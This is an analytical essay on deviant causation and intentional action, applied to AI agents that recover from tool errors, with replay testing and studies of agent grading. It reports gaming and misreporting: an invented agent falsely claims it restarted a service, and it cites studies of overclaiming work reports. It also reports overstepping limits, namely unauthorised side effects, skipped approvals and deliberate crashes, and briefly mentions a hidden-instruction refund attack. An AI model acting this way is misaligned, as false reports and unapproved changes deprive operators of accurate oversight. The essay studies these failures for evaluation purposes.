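Finally, a success can be only partly deviant. An agent may carry out most of a plan with good control, get past one obstacle by luck and continue as planned. Shepherd thinks that some deviance is compatible with acting intentionally, though he does not say how much. His account lets us say which parts of the work the agent controlled. Suppose an AI agent has to make ten changes to a system and makes nine correctly, but the tenth results from a misfire combined with a quirk of the environment. We could reasonably say that it made nine of the changes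 intentionally. Whether it also completed the whole task intentionally depends on how important the lucky step was.

### When the odd mechanism always works

The hardest cases for both accounts combine strangeness with complete reliability. Lisa Miracchi calls them *systematic Gettier cases*. In her example, Creola's friend Fred goes on a long trip and reports every day to George, who is supposed to pass the news on to Creola. As a joke, Fred tells George the opposite of what happened. George, also as a joke, tells Creola the opposite of what Fred told him, so she always hears the truth. Creola is normally good at judging what people tell her, and would have noticed signs of deceit in George if she had not been listening in her usual trusting way. Miracchi judges that Creola's true beliefs are not knowledge.

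Shepherd gives a parallel case about action, inspired by one of Sosa's. Robin, an expert archer, often plays a game in which his friend John tells him where a target is and Robin hits it. This time the arrow has to curve around a bend. Out of Robin's sight, a strange wind pushes it off course, but then its tail grazes a tree, which puts it back on target. In these circumstances Robin's way of shooting is reliable. Did he hit the target intentionally?

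Sosa's account implies that Robin did not. He succeeded and shot competently, but the wind and the tree brought the arrow to the target, so the hit does not manifest his competence. The verdict would be the same if the route were reliable. If a ray destroyed every falling glass just before it landed, the breakages would still not manifest their fragility.

Sosa's own description of competence makes this position harder to defend. He holds that a driver's complete competence includes her *skill*, her *shape* (such as being awake and sober), and her *situation* (such as a working car and passable roads). The driver may not know who keeps the roads clear. It is difficult to say why a clear road belongs to her situation while a tree that always corrects Robin's arrow does not belong to his.

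Shepherd thinks that Robin hits the target intentionally. He argues that the contrary intuition comes from imagining a different case, in which the wind could easily have blown another way. If the wind and the tree work like this every time, they are part of how things are in that place, and no luck is involved. If they do not, Robin hits the target by ordinary luck and therefore unintentionally, as Shepherd's account says. In his view, it also does not matter that Robin cannot see or correct what happens beyond the bend. Many intentional actions include stages that the agent cannot observe or change, a point Shepherd had already made about Mike's dice.

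Neither philosopher discusses a version of the pig case that is reliable in this way, but we can work out what their accounts imply. Suppose fences funnel a herd towards the only spot where a victim could stand, and the pigs charge at every shot. The gunman, who knows none of this, fires and misses by a wide margin. The pigs kill his victim, as they would have done wherever the bullet went.

On Sosa's account the gunman still did not kill intentionally. He shot badly, and even if he had shot well, the death would not have manifested his marksmanship. Shepherd's account seems to imply that the gunman did kill intentionally. The victim dies in every variation of the circumstances, the route through the pigs always leads to his death, and the plan caused the shot. The gunman's false belief that the bullet would kill the victim does not rule this out. Shepherd describes a high jumper, Harriet,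 who always sees the bar as higher than it is and jumps better because of it, and he concludes that a plan can be good without being accurate.

Shepherd could avoid this verdict by requiring the agent to succeed by the planned means. Robin's arrow hit the target, as he planned, whereas the gunman's bullet never hit anyone. Since Shepherd lets us measure success against either the goal or the means, he could say that the gunman non-deviantly caused the death but failed to shoot his victim. But that wouldn't answer our original question of whether the gunman killed his victim intentionally.

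The gunman's reason for expecting success seems to lack a connection to the reliable mechanism. By contrast, a local man might have fired from the same place many times. He has never seen the pigs, but he has learned that whoever stands on that spot dies when he fires. Like people who took aspirin before anyone understood how it worked, he relies on a method with a good record. If he fires in order to kill, it is natural to say that he kills intentionally, and he has arguably acquired a competence of the kind Sosa requires. The gunman, a newcomer, has the same success rate, but he was relying on his aim. Robin's case is similar. If he has often made that shot around that bend, his confidence rests on a record of shots affected by the wind and the tree. If it is his first attempt there, he is relying on his knowledge of how arrows normally fly, and his success looks more like luck.

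The watchdog in the web-service example could be equally reliable. If any bad restart command on that machine caused a crash, and every crash caused a reboot that brought the web service back, the agent would succeed whichever service it named. If it has learned from earlier attempts that issuing a restart command on this machine brings the web service back, it has a method that works, even if it is wrong about how. If it was instead relying on having the right name, its success comes from the way someone set up the machine. Replaying the run on a machine without a watchdog would show how much of the success is due to the watchdog, because an agent that names the wrong service would fail there.

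## Judging errors that are noticed and corrected on the way

So far the gunman has fired only one shot, but most attempts last longer. Someone driving to a friend's house may take a wrong turn and double back, but she is driving to her friend's house the whole time, and nobody thinks the wrong turn made her arrival unintentional. A gunman who sees that he has missed, or an AI agent that receives an error message, can also correct what went wrong.

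### Acting as guidance

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the person is guiding it as it happens, whatever caused it. Guidance does not require constant intervention. In his example, a driver coasting downhill is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is prepared to intervene and could do so effectively. For Frankfurt, behaviour is purposive when something is ready to compensate for interference with its course. In an action, the agent himself is ready to do this, rather than a mechanism inside him like the one that adjusts his pupils to the light.

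Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, uses this idea against the causal theory. He argues that deviant cases trouble us because the agent lacks control. The climber does not control the rope when he lets go of it, and the gunman does not control the pigs. If intentional action requires control, having the right mental causes is not enough.

Di Nucci also argues that adding detail to the agent's plan does not help, because we can keep inventing deviant routes that fit the more detailed plan. Even a perfect match between plan and route may not be enough. In one case, Ian plans the exact path of his bullet through Jen's forehead, and the bullet follows it to the centimetre, but only because an invisible superhero takes control of it halfway. Di Nucci denies that Ian killed Jen at all.

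His diagnosis of Ian's case is too strong as he states it. He says that Ian killed Jen only if he controlled the events that caused her death, including the bullet. But nobody can adjust a bullet in flight, so if control means guidance in Frankfurt's sense, no gunman kills anyone intentionally. Frankfurt was writing about bodily movements, which people can correct while making them. To apply his idea to distal results, we should look at the whole attempt, which a gunman can guide by watching where the bullet goes and firing again.

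Mele defends the causal theory by arguing that guidance itself depends on mental causes. The driver could not be satisfied with the car's speed and direction unless he had some desire or intention about its movement, and it is natural to say that he coasts because of that desire or intention. Di Nucci replies that Mele shows only that we can attribute such an intention to the driver, not that we must. The driver may intend only to get home, and may leave the car alone because coasting does not interfere with that.

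Di Nucci adds an argument by Carolina Sartorio about a bystander who does not jump into the water to save a drowning child. Sartorio holds that the bystander doesn't jump in because he did not form an intention to jump, rather than because he formed an intention not to. If the coasting driver's inaction is similar, an intention to coast does not explain it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both can accept that someone who corrects an error must still have her aim and some ability to act on it. Di Nucci's driver still intends to get home, and Di Nucci grants that intervening may require an intention of this general kind. Some causal theorists have also included guidance in their accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kieran Setiya, who holds that in a basic action the agent's desire both causes the behaviour and continues to guide it towards its object.

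### Four ways the gunman's story could go on

Suppose the gunman misses by a wide margin, sees that he has missed, and still wants the man dead.

In one continuation, the pigs run off harmlessly, and he fires again and hits. He still intends to kill the man by shooting him, but he has a new plan for this shot, which is to aim differently. The death happens according to that plan, so he kills the man intentionally. The miss matters no more than the driver's wrong turn. Being ready to fire again also gives him more control than any single shot does. If each shot has a 10% chance of killing and the victim cannot escape, twenty shots give him about an 88% chance of success.

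In another version, he sees the herd running loose and fires beyond it to turn it towards the victim. If the pigs trample the victim because he turned them, he has killed intentionally, by a new plan with a new means. He was lucky that the pigs were running, but he used that luck on purpose. Similarly, a footballer whose shot hits the post may be lucky that the ball comes back to her, but if she then kicks it into the net, she scores intentionally. The new plan must make a difference, though. If the herd was already heading for the victim and would have killed him at the same moment anyway, the second shot achieved nothing and the death is still a fluke.

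Di Nucci is less sure about killings that use pigs, because a person cannot really control a herd. He appeals to the view that people do not intend results they believe they will probably fail to achieve, such as a first-time golfer's hole-in-one. But if the threshold is a 50% chance, as he suggests, the view also implies that Albert Pujols did not intend his base hits, since he failed in well over half of his attempts. A gunman who can turn the pigs back whenever they swerve may have more control over the result than a good batter.

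The hardest continuation is the one in which he sees the pigs heading for the victim, lowers his gun and lets it happen. He resembles the coasting driver, who also leaves alone something that is going his way. But there are two different things he might be able to do:

- If he could stop the pigs, or shout a warning, he intentionally lets the man die.
- If he could also keep the pigs on course, and would do so if they swerved, the stampede is under his guidance in Frankfurt's sense. There is then a good case that he kills the man intentionally, even though he does nothing more.
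- If he could do neither, he is only a spectator who likes what he sees, and the death is as accidental as in the original story.

It is less clear here whether he has a new plan. Mele would presumably say that he intends to let the pigs do it. On Di Nucci's view, he may simply still want the man dead and have no reason to interfere. The verdict depends more on what he could and would have done than on whether Mele or Di Nucci is right.

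Finally, suppose he reloads and takes aim, but the pigs kill the victim before he fires. He has noticed his error, and his new plan would almost certainly have worked, but he never carried it out, so the plan did not cause the death. The pigs were running because of his first shot, and the killing is as unintentional as it would have been had he not reloaded.

| What he does after missing | New plan | What the plan covers | Is the killing intentional? |
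|---|---|---|---|
| Fires again and hits | Yes | A second, better-aimed shot | Yes |
| Drives the pigs at the victim | Yes | Death by trampling | Yes, if his driving made a difference |
| Lets the pigs come | Disputed | At most, leaving the pigs alone | Arguably, if he could and would have kept them on course |
| Reloads, but the pigs arrive first | Yes | A second shot that he never fires | No |

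The AI agent that crashed the wrong process could be in any of these positions. It could notice the mistake and restart the web service under its correct name. It could decide that a reboot would also bring the service back, and order one itself. It could see that the watchdog is about to reboot the machine and wait, ready to restart the service if that fails to bring it back. Or it could still be looking up the correct name when the watchdog reboots the machine. In the last case the recovery is still an accident, although the agent had found its error and was about to fix it.

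### Three ways of calling a tool again

When a tool call returns an error, an agent that calls the tool again may be doing one of three quite different things.

The agent may have diagnosed the error and changed the call. For instance, if the call fails with an error because no service has the name it gave, the agent can list the services, find the right name and use it. This is like the gunman's corrected second shot.

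An agent that repeats a failed call may be doing so blindly, with no idea why the call failed. A call with a wrong name in it will fail every time, but one that failed because of a temporary fault, such as a brief loss of connection, may succeed when repeated. An agent that repeats a call because it has evidence of such a fault is not acting blindly. The repeated call is identical in both cases, so to tell them apart we need to know what the agent relied on.

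The error message may also be false. Suppose an agent sends a payment and it goes through, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent sees a timeout and pays again. This is like a gunman who kills his victim with the first shot, does not see him fall, and fires again. The first shot killed the man as planned, so the killing was intentional even though the gunman believed he had missed. Likewise, the agent made the payment intentionally with its first call. The second call, meant as a correction, caused an error because the customer has now paid twice.

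### How often agents recover

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested twelve language models on 1,106 tasks in which something was wrong with the tools. They used five kinds of fault:

- the tool no longer matches its documentation;
- the call gets garbled on its way to the tool;
- the tool crashes or times out;
- the result comes back in an unexpected form;
- several sources disagree.

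Every task could still be solved, for example by retrying, switching tools or checking one source against another. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, and the other eleven each solved fewer than half.

Immediately after their first failed call, models most often went back to the same tool, in 44% to 76% of cases depending on the model. This habit was only weakly associated with accuracy. The retry rate was high for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, but also for GPT-4o, which had a solve rate of 35.9%. The researchers conclude that success depends on whether the response fits the fault. However, an agent that returns to the same tool may have corrected its arguments, so these figures do not distinguish blind retries from corrected ones.

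A further experiment with five models on 200 of the tasks supports their conclusion more directly. When a model failed a task, the researchers gave it either ten more rounds or a brief hint saying what was wrong with the tools. The extra rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, and the hints by 25.5 to 35.5. GPT-5.4-Mini solved 84% of the tasks with a hint, compared with 52% with extra rounds. The models could often fix a problem that they had not been able to identify. A recovery after a hint can still be the agent's own achievement, since people also act intentionally on what others tell them, but it is not evidence that the agent could have found the fault itself.

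Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, studied false and ambiguous error messages. They simulated two office tasks. One was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They made some operations time out after taking effect, take effect only in part or stay invisible for a while. They compared an agent that retried immediately with one whose software retried only after checking that the operation had not already taken effect. This software also labelled each request so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat.

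They ran each version 25 times on each task at each of three fault levels, for a total of 300 runs, all with one small Google model. The table shows the results at the highest fault level.

| Task | Measure | Immediate retry | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Task completed | 64% | 100% |
| Activate a customer | Duplicate actions | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | Task completed | 96% | 100% |
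| Record an invoice | Duplicate actions | 76% | 20% |

In the invoice task, the agent that retried immediately nearly always reached the required final state, but in three out of four runs it did something twice that it should have done once.

Mansoor and colleagues write that the fall in duplicates was significant in every setting, but their table gives p-values of 0.0502 and 0.0622 for the customer task at the two lower levels of fault, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison also favours checking because the researchers instructed the first agent not to check. It therefore measures the benefit of checking over blind retries, not over what the model would have done without that instruction.

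A separate test on the customer task added a version that checked but never retried. It completed about 80% of its runs and duplicated actions in 20%, while the version that checked and retried completed about 72% and duplicated actions in 28%. The difference is small, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from checking what had happened.

The faults in these two studies came from fixed lists. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, instead started from tasks that an agent had already solved by typing commands in a terminal. They used a language model to find an assumption the successful run had relied on, such as that it could write files to a certain folder. Then they changed the environment to make the assumption false, but kept the instructions and the test of success the same. They kept a changed task only if the old solution failed and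 a different one worked.

In one task, the agent has to pack two log files into an archive without any folder names. The researchers had changed a hidden setting so that the archiving program added a folder name to each file. GPT-5.4-mini detected the wrong names in two runs. In one, it identified an inherited setting as a possible cause, switched it off, rebuilt the archive and checked the names. In the other, it repeated the command, got the same wrong names and stopped without fixing them.

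Seven models attempted 345 pairs of original and changed tasks, drawn from three collections. On the changed tasks, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4% in the first collection, from 63.6% to 37.6% in the second and from 56.2% to 39.8% in the third. When the instructions described the change, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance on the first collection.

Singh and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs on changed tasks from the first collection. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. But GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and found a way round it in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20.

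Agents that changed their approach after diagnosing a problem completed the task in 57% to 96% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 16% to 70% for agents that changed it without a diagnosis. The completion rate was higher with a diagnosis for every model. This does not prove that diagnosis caused the success, because problems that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to solve, and the labels were assigned by a language model that had access to each run's outcome.

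Singh and colleagues found fewer blind repeats than Tian and colleagues' figures might suggest. The share of runs with at least one ranged from 9.8% for GPT-5.5 to 40.7% for Grok-4.20. Singh and colleagues counted a step as a retry only if the agent repeated a failed approach or made a superficial change that kept the false assumption, while Tian and colleagues counted any return to the same tool. The tasks also differed, so the figures do not conflict.

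### What a recovery rate leaves out

Evaluators can summarise results like these in a *recovery rate*, which is usually a simple fraction:

recovery rate = (runs with at least one error that end in success) ÷ (runs with at least one error)

Suppose an agent receives an error in 100 runs and completes the task in 60 of them, a recovery rate of 60%. The invented figures below show how those 60 successes might have come about.

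| How the run succeeded | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found the cause and changed its call | 24 |
| The agent repeated the call blindly, and the fault had passed | 16 |
| The operation had gone through before the error message | 12 |
| An environment quirk, such as a watchdog, produced the result | 8 |

Only the 24 runs in the top row are clear cases of the agent correcting an error. Another agent could have the same recovery rate with 60 such runs or with none. The rate also doesn't measure side effects, so a run in which the agent paid a bill twice may count as a full recovery.

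A recovery rate also depends on which errors are counted. If evaluators count only errors that a tool reports, they miss calls that do the wrong thing without an error message. For example, an agent that restarts the wrong service may be told that the restart succeeded. An agent that makes many trivial errors, such as mistyping a command and immediately retyping it, can also have a higher recovery rate than a more careful agent whose few errors are serious.

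### When a recovery makes the result intentional

The gunman's four continuations and the three kinds of repeated call suggest that a correction makes the result intentional if the following conditions hold:

1. The agent responds to a sign that the attempt has gone wrong or is not yet complete.
2. Before the result comes about, the agent acts on a new or amended plan, or holds back while able and ready to intervene.
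3. The result comes about through that action or guidance, and not merely as a leftover effect of the original error.
4. The new route works roughly for the reason the agent relied on.

The gunman who reloads too late fails the third condition, as does the agent that is looking up the right name when the watchdog reboots the machine. The fourth condition is necessary because a correction can itself be deviant. If the gunman's second shot also misses and stampedes a second herd, he has noticed and responded to his error, but the death is just as accidental.

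The first condition requires a response to the error but not a diagnosis of it, because requiring a diagnosis would demand too much thought. A tennis player adjusts her racket when the ball swerves, without forming any opinion about what went wrong. In Singh and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 70% of the runs in which it changed its approach without any visible diagnosis. Some of these successes may have been luck, and others competent adjustments that the model did not explain. We could separate them by changing the fault slightly and checking whether the agent's response changes to suit it, which is the idea behind the sensitivity conditions on control.

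The second condition accepts readiness to intervene in place of a new plan, so it allows for Di Nucci's coasting driver, who needs no plan to coast. But readiness can be hard to establish. If an AI agent waits while the machine reboots, the run may not show whether the agent would have acted had the reboot failed. Replaying the run with a failed reboot would provide some evidence.

The conditions can also count success through persistence as intentional, which may seem too generous. Someone with twenty keys might try each in turn until the door opens. She never diagnoses anything and only rules out keys one at a time. She still opens the door intentionally, because she planned to try every key and knew the plan was good. An AI agent that tries every service name until the health check passes likewise restores the service intentionally. It may also have interrupted a dozen other services,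 but that is an objection to its method, which we can judge separately. The success is a fluke, though, if the agent has no reason to think that another attempt will help, as when it sends the same misspelt command ten times and someone happens to create a service with that name before the last attempt.

The conditions also exclude results that the agent discovers afterwards. Suppose our agent crashes the wrong process, loses its connection, and reconnects to find that the web service is running. It reads the log, works out what happened and reports it accurately. This is good conduct, and it may be more useful to the operator than the repair. But the service was already running when the agent worked this out, so its understanding did not contribute to the repair.

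## Judging one AI agent's run from start to finish

A reviewer of a real run has the agent's log, the machine's own records and perhaps a copy of the machine to experiment on. To show how to use all three, we work through the web-service case with an invented run and figures.

An operator tells an agent that the web service has stopped responding and asks it to get the service running again. Two programs on the machine have similar names. `shop-front` is the web service, and `shop-feed` sends new orders to a warehouse.

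| Step | What the agent did | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Called the health check | To learn whether the service answers | No answer |
| 2 | Opened the machine's notes | To find the service's name | The notes listed both programs correctly |
| 3 | Wrote "The web service has hung, so I will restart it" | | |
| 4 | Issued `restart shop-feed` | A message confirming the restart | No message, and after a minute the connection dropped |
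| 5 | Reconnected | A working connection | A connection, and a notice that the machine had started 40 seconds earlier |
| 6 | Called the health check | A pass | A pass |
| 7 | Told the operator "I restarted the web service, and it is answering again" | | |

The agent never opened the machine's log, which records the rest of what happened. The command stopped `shop-feed` while it was writing a file, and `shop-feed` crashed when it tried to start again. The watchdog, which reboots the machine if certain programs stay down for a minute, then rebooted it, and `shop-front` started along with everything else.

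### Working through the log

At step 3, before it issued the command, the agent wrote down its plan to restart the web service. The plan did not include a crash or a reboot.

The agent did not say what it expected from each call, so the reviewer has to work out the third column from the plan. She should do this before reading the fourth, because once she knows that the connection dropped, she may be tempted to see that as the expected result of a restart.

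The restart command is the first call whose effect differs from the expected one, but the mistake may have begun earlier. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and issues the refund in the next step. In our log the notes were correct, so the mistake began when the agent wrote the wrong name in the command. If the notes had swapped the two names, the agent would have made a reasonable choice from bad information.

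The reviewer should also check whether the wrong name was just an unlucky draw from the model's candidate words, which would make this a case of basic deviance. If she cannot see the model's scores, she can rerun the agent many times from the moment before the command. If it usually picks `shop-feed`, the call was a misfire.

The best way to find out what produced the passing health check is to work backwards. The check passed because `shop-front` was running, `shop-front` was running because the machine had just booted, and the machine had booted because the watchdog reacted to the crash. The reviewer should also confirm that the check tested the right thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pushed a fix and reported the live system as "deployed and healthy". The healthy result came from an older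 version, and the new one had not yet started.

The agent had three signs that something had gone wrong: the missing confirmation, the dropped connection and the recent start time. It mentioned none of them, though it may still have noticed them. By the time it reconnected, noticing them could have improved only its report.

The final message correctly says that the service is answering, as the health check confirms, but it wrongly says that the agent restarted the web service. The agent crashed a different program. An accurate message would have been: "I restarted the wrong program by mistake. The machine then rebooted, and the web service came back. Please check `shop-feed`." The message the agent sent would also fit a faultless run, so someone who reads only the message cannot tell the two runs apart. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) found the same limit in automated graders.

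### The replay test

So far the reviewer has only interpreted records. *DoVer* (2025), a method for debugging groups of agents, treats an explanation drawn from logs as an untested hypothesis until someone changes something and reruns the system. To test her explanation, the reviewer can restore the machine and the agent's conversation to the moment before the misfire, issue the same wrong command, and let the agent continue by itself, 50 times with the watchdog on and 50 times with it off.

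| Watchdog | Replays in which the web service recovers | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 49 of 50 | 98% | 89% to nearly 100% |
| Off | 3 of 50 | 6% | 1% to 17% |

Switching off the watchdog lowers the success rate by 92 percentage points, so the watchdog explains nearly all of the successes. In the three recoveries without it, the agent saw the health check fail, found the right name and restarted the right program.

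We already know how the run with the watchdog on ended, and replaying it shows that the replay procedure itself does not change the result. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests explanations of failed runs, includes a similar control. It replaces one action and lets the agent continue five times, then lets the agent continue five times from its original action. The measured effect is the difference between the two success rates.

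A single replay of each kind would not be enough, because agents often behave differently when given the same task twice. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models repeatedly on 20 administrative tasks, starting from a fresh database each time. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 made a change without waiting for the required approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test would miss the problem about 84% of the time, and it would take 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

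The watchdog was not the only cause of the recovery, because it would have done nothing without the crash. When several steps work only in combination, Shah divides the credit using the *Shapley value*, which averages what each factor adds over every order in which one could introduce the factors. We can apply this to the command and the watchdog, assuming that the service never recovers if the agent does nothing:

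- The command adds 6 points if we introduce it first and 98 if the watchdog is already there, an average of 52.
- The watchdog adds nothing if we introduce it first and 92 points after the command, an average of 46.

The two shares add up to the 98% success rate, but they only measure how much each factor contributed to the result, not whether it was intentional. The gunman's shot was indispensable to his victim's death, but that did not make the killing intentional.

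### Why the replays do not settle whether the agent was skilled

The success rate depends on what we treat as fixed. If the watchdog is a permanent part of the system, the 98% rate is the relevant one for this machine. If somebody installed it for a week's trial, the 6% rate is a better guide to what the agent can do. For an agent that works on many machines, the rate is somewhere in between. If 30 out of 100 machines have such a watchdog, the wrong command will lead to a recovery about 34% of the time.

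The other reason is that an agent that knew about the watchdog and crashed `shop-feed` on purpose could produce the same figures, because its method would also work with the watchdog on and usually fail with it off. The replays show that the result depended on the watchdog, but they don't show whether the agent was relying on it.

To find that out, the reviewer has to change what the agent believes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) distinguishes changes to the environment from changes to the history the agent can see. Switching off the watchdog changes the environment. The reviewer could instead leave it on, tell the agent before step 4 that it is off, and let the agent choose its own command. An agent that was counting on a reboot should now do something else, while one that had never considered the watchdog should still try to restart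 the service. The test is imperfect because mentioning the watchdog might prompt the agent to check its command more carefully.

### Research on replay, and its limits

Most researchers who use replay want to know which step caused a run to fail. The simplest method is to ask a language model to read the record and pick the step, but Shah reports that the best such judges are right only about 14% of the time on a standard test. Replay tests steps by experiment instead, but researchers disagree about which step to look for. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success, assuming we know the ideal action at every step.

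Shah does not assume this. His method has the agent decide again at a given step and continue from there, and picks the *latest* step at which this still changes the result. He chooses the latest because deciding again at an early step also means deciding again at every later one, so a harmless early step can seem important merely because the agent gets another chance at the crucial decision. For a lucky success like ours, the reviewer instead looks for changes that would have turned success into failure.

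Shah tested his method only on artificial examples with known answers, and used no real tools with side effects. Two problems make real runs harder to replay.

Randomness is easier to handle than a systematic difference between the replays and the original run. Shah notes that hosted models can give different outputs even at settings meant to remove randomness, partly because the provider processes requests in batches of varying size. He therefore recommends reporting how often a replay reproduces the recorded action, though *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* points out that he does not report this himself. More replays reduce random error, but *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that averaging cannot generally remove a systematic shift. For example, if the reviewer's copy of the machine boots faster than the original, the web service may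 be up before the agent's health check in every replay, when in real use it would sometimes still be down.

State that the reviewer cannot restore is a harder problem. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a method that saves a program's files and memory so that several replays can start from the same point. The method has to close open network connections when it restores the saved files and memory. Its checks can detect visible failures, but they do not prove that the restored state is identical when outside services or independently timed events are involved. Our case has both, since the warehouse is an outside service and the watchdog runs on a timer.

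The alternative is to start over and repeat the recorded actions, but *Belayer* (2026) points out that many actions have lasting effects, which repeating them would duplicate. A reviewer who replays our run 100 times on a machine connected to the real warehouse might send the same orders each time. She should use a simulated warehouse, but then her results hold only as far as the simulation is accurate.

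### Four versions of the run

Small changes to the story change the verdict. In all four versions below, the final health check passes.

- **Unaware.** The run goes as in the log.
- **Corrected.** When no confirmation arrives, the agent checks the list of programs and sees its mistake. It gets `shop-feed` running again within the minute, so the watchdog does nothing, and then restarts `shop-front`.
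- **Relying on the watchdog.** The agent has read the watchdog's settings and writes beforehand that it will crash `shop-feed` to force a reboot.
- **Overtaken.** The agent issues `restart shop-front`, which is the right command. But another program had crashed a minute earlier for unrelated reasons, and the watchdog reboots the machine before the command runs.

The table shows whether the agent intentionally got the service running again, according to each kind of account.

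| Version | Plan-matching | Knowledge | Competence | Where the verdicts can differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | No | No | Sosa: no. Shepherd: arguably yes if the watchdog is permanent | Whether a reliable mechanism counts if the agent does not know about it |
| Corrected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether we judge the agent by its original plan or its amended one |
| Relying on the watchdog | Yes | Yes, unless its information was right by luck | Yes | Whether luck in learning a method matters |
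| Overtaken | No | No, though it knew what to do | No | Whether knowing a method is enough when something else does the work |

The two accounts based on skill disagree about the unaware agent, as they did about the herd that charges at every shot. For Sosa, naming the wrong program manifests no competence. Shepherd counts how often the agent succeeds, and on this machine the wrong name leads to a recovery 98% of the time. He would agree with Sosa if he counted only success by the planned means, because the wrong command never restarts the web service directly.

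The corrected version produces a disagreement only if we judge the agent by its plan at step 3, which was to issue one command. As with the gunman who fires again, it makes more sense to use the plan the agent was acting on when the result came about. The watchdog played no part, so switching it off would not have changed anything.

The agent that relies on the watchdog succeeds by the route it planned. Under a strict version of the Knowledge Hypothesis, it still would not succeed intentionally if the settings it read were out of date and only happened to match the real ones. The same applies to the gunman who acts on a made-up story about pigs that happens to be true. The agent also crashes `shop-feed` intentionally, since it uses the crash to bring about the recovery. It deserves more credit for the recovery and more blame for the crash than the unaware agent does.

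The overtaken version is not a case of consequential deviance, because the agent's command never ran and so did not cause the recovery. On a loose knowledge account, it might still count as a success because the agent knew a way to restart the service and tried to use it, even though the service came back another way.

The replay test also works poorly on this version. If the reviewer switches off the watchdog, the agent's command still restarts the service, and if she withholds the command, the watchdog's reboot does. Someone who looked only at success rates might therefore conclude that neither the command nor the watchdog mattered. The reviewer would need the machine's log to see which one restarted the service in the original run.

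### What the verdict means for the operator

The operator wanted a working web service and has one in every version, but the versions differ in whether he can believe the agent's message, what else he needs to repair, and what he should do when the service next hangs.

The unaware agent's message is false even though the task succeeded, and false reports are common. Yang and colleagues examined 435 randomly sampled work reports by coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had admitted were wrong, they found 13 in which the agent reported work on one thing as work on another. Our agent's claim to have restarted the web service is an error of this kind.

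An agent's message may also be least reliable when the agent took the most unusual route. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,851 sessions and found that the reports resembled their stated plans more closely when the agents' actions departed further from those plans. In our run, the agent likewise reported what it had planned to do.

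This need not be deliberate deception. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of intent by testing only whether evidence in the agent's own record contradicts its final message. By that test our agent overclaimed, since it had read the notes and its own command contained the wrong name. The researchers asked twelve models to review sets of files. When the models did not open every file, their final messages claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap 80% of the time.

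The operator may also have side effects to repair. While `shop-feed` was down, the warehouse received no orders, and the file `shop-feed` was writing may be damaged. The operator never told the agent to leave other programs alone, but he would have expected it to. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), eleven models attempted 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also made a change the user had not authorised. Many of the tasks were ambiguous, and the correct response to them was to ask a question first. On the other tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

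A check of the final state can miss such changes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes an agent that created two records when the user had asked for one. The agent still passed because the check required only a matching record. Our health check has the same weakness, since it tests the web service but not `shop-feed`.

The operator also needs to know what to do next time. If he believes the unaware agent, he will conclude that restarting the web service cures this kind of fault. That may be true, but this run is no evidence for it, because nobody restarted the web service on its own. The overtaken run is no evidence for it either, although it shows that the agent can find the right command. The corrected run is good evidence, and its method should work on machines without a watchdog. Relying on the watchdog works only while the watchdog is in place, and it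 interrupts the warehouse's orders every time.

The unaware agent might also save a note that `restart shop-feed` brings the web service back. Another agent following the note on this machine would almost always succeed, but by a method that crashes the order system, and nobody reading the note would know why it worked.

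## Grading many runs by result, by route or by both

People who compare AI agents have hundreds or thousands of runs to grade, too many to spend an afternoon on each. They usually report a pass rate, the share of runs that reach the required result. A run in which a watchdog happened to repair the service then counts the same as one in which the agent found and fixed the fault.

### Grading by the final state

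*Outcome-based grading* scores a run only by its final state or answer. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, define it formally. Each of their 40 tasks, which involve tools such as email, calendars and files, has a prompt, a starting environment, a target and a program that checks the result. The agent gets only the prompt and the environment. It succeeds if

s_H ∈ S_G

where s_H is the state of the system when the agent stops and S_G is the set of acceptable final states. The steps in between do not appear in the condition. Two widely used benchmarks work in a similar way. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix a reported fault in real software and accepts the fix if it passes the tests. τ-bench has an agent serve a simulated customer and checks mainly whether the company's database ends up as it should.

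Grading by result dominates for good reasons. It is cheap because one program can check every run of a task. Liang and colleagues spent $35 to $40 and an hour or two building each task, but could then grade eleven models on it automatically. The grade is also hard to dispute, since a meeting, for example, is either in the calendar or it isn't. And an agent that reaches an acceptable state by a route nobody had thought of gets full marks.

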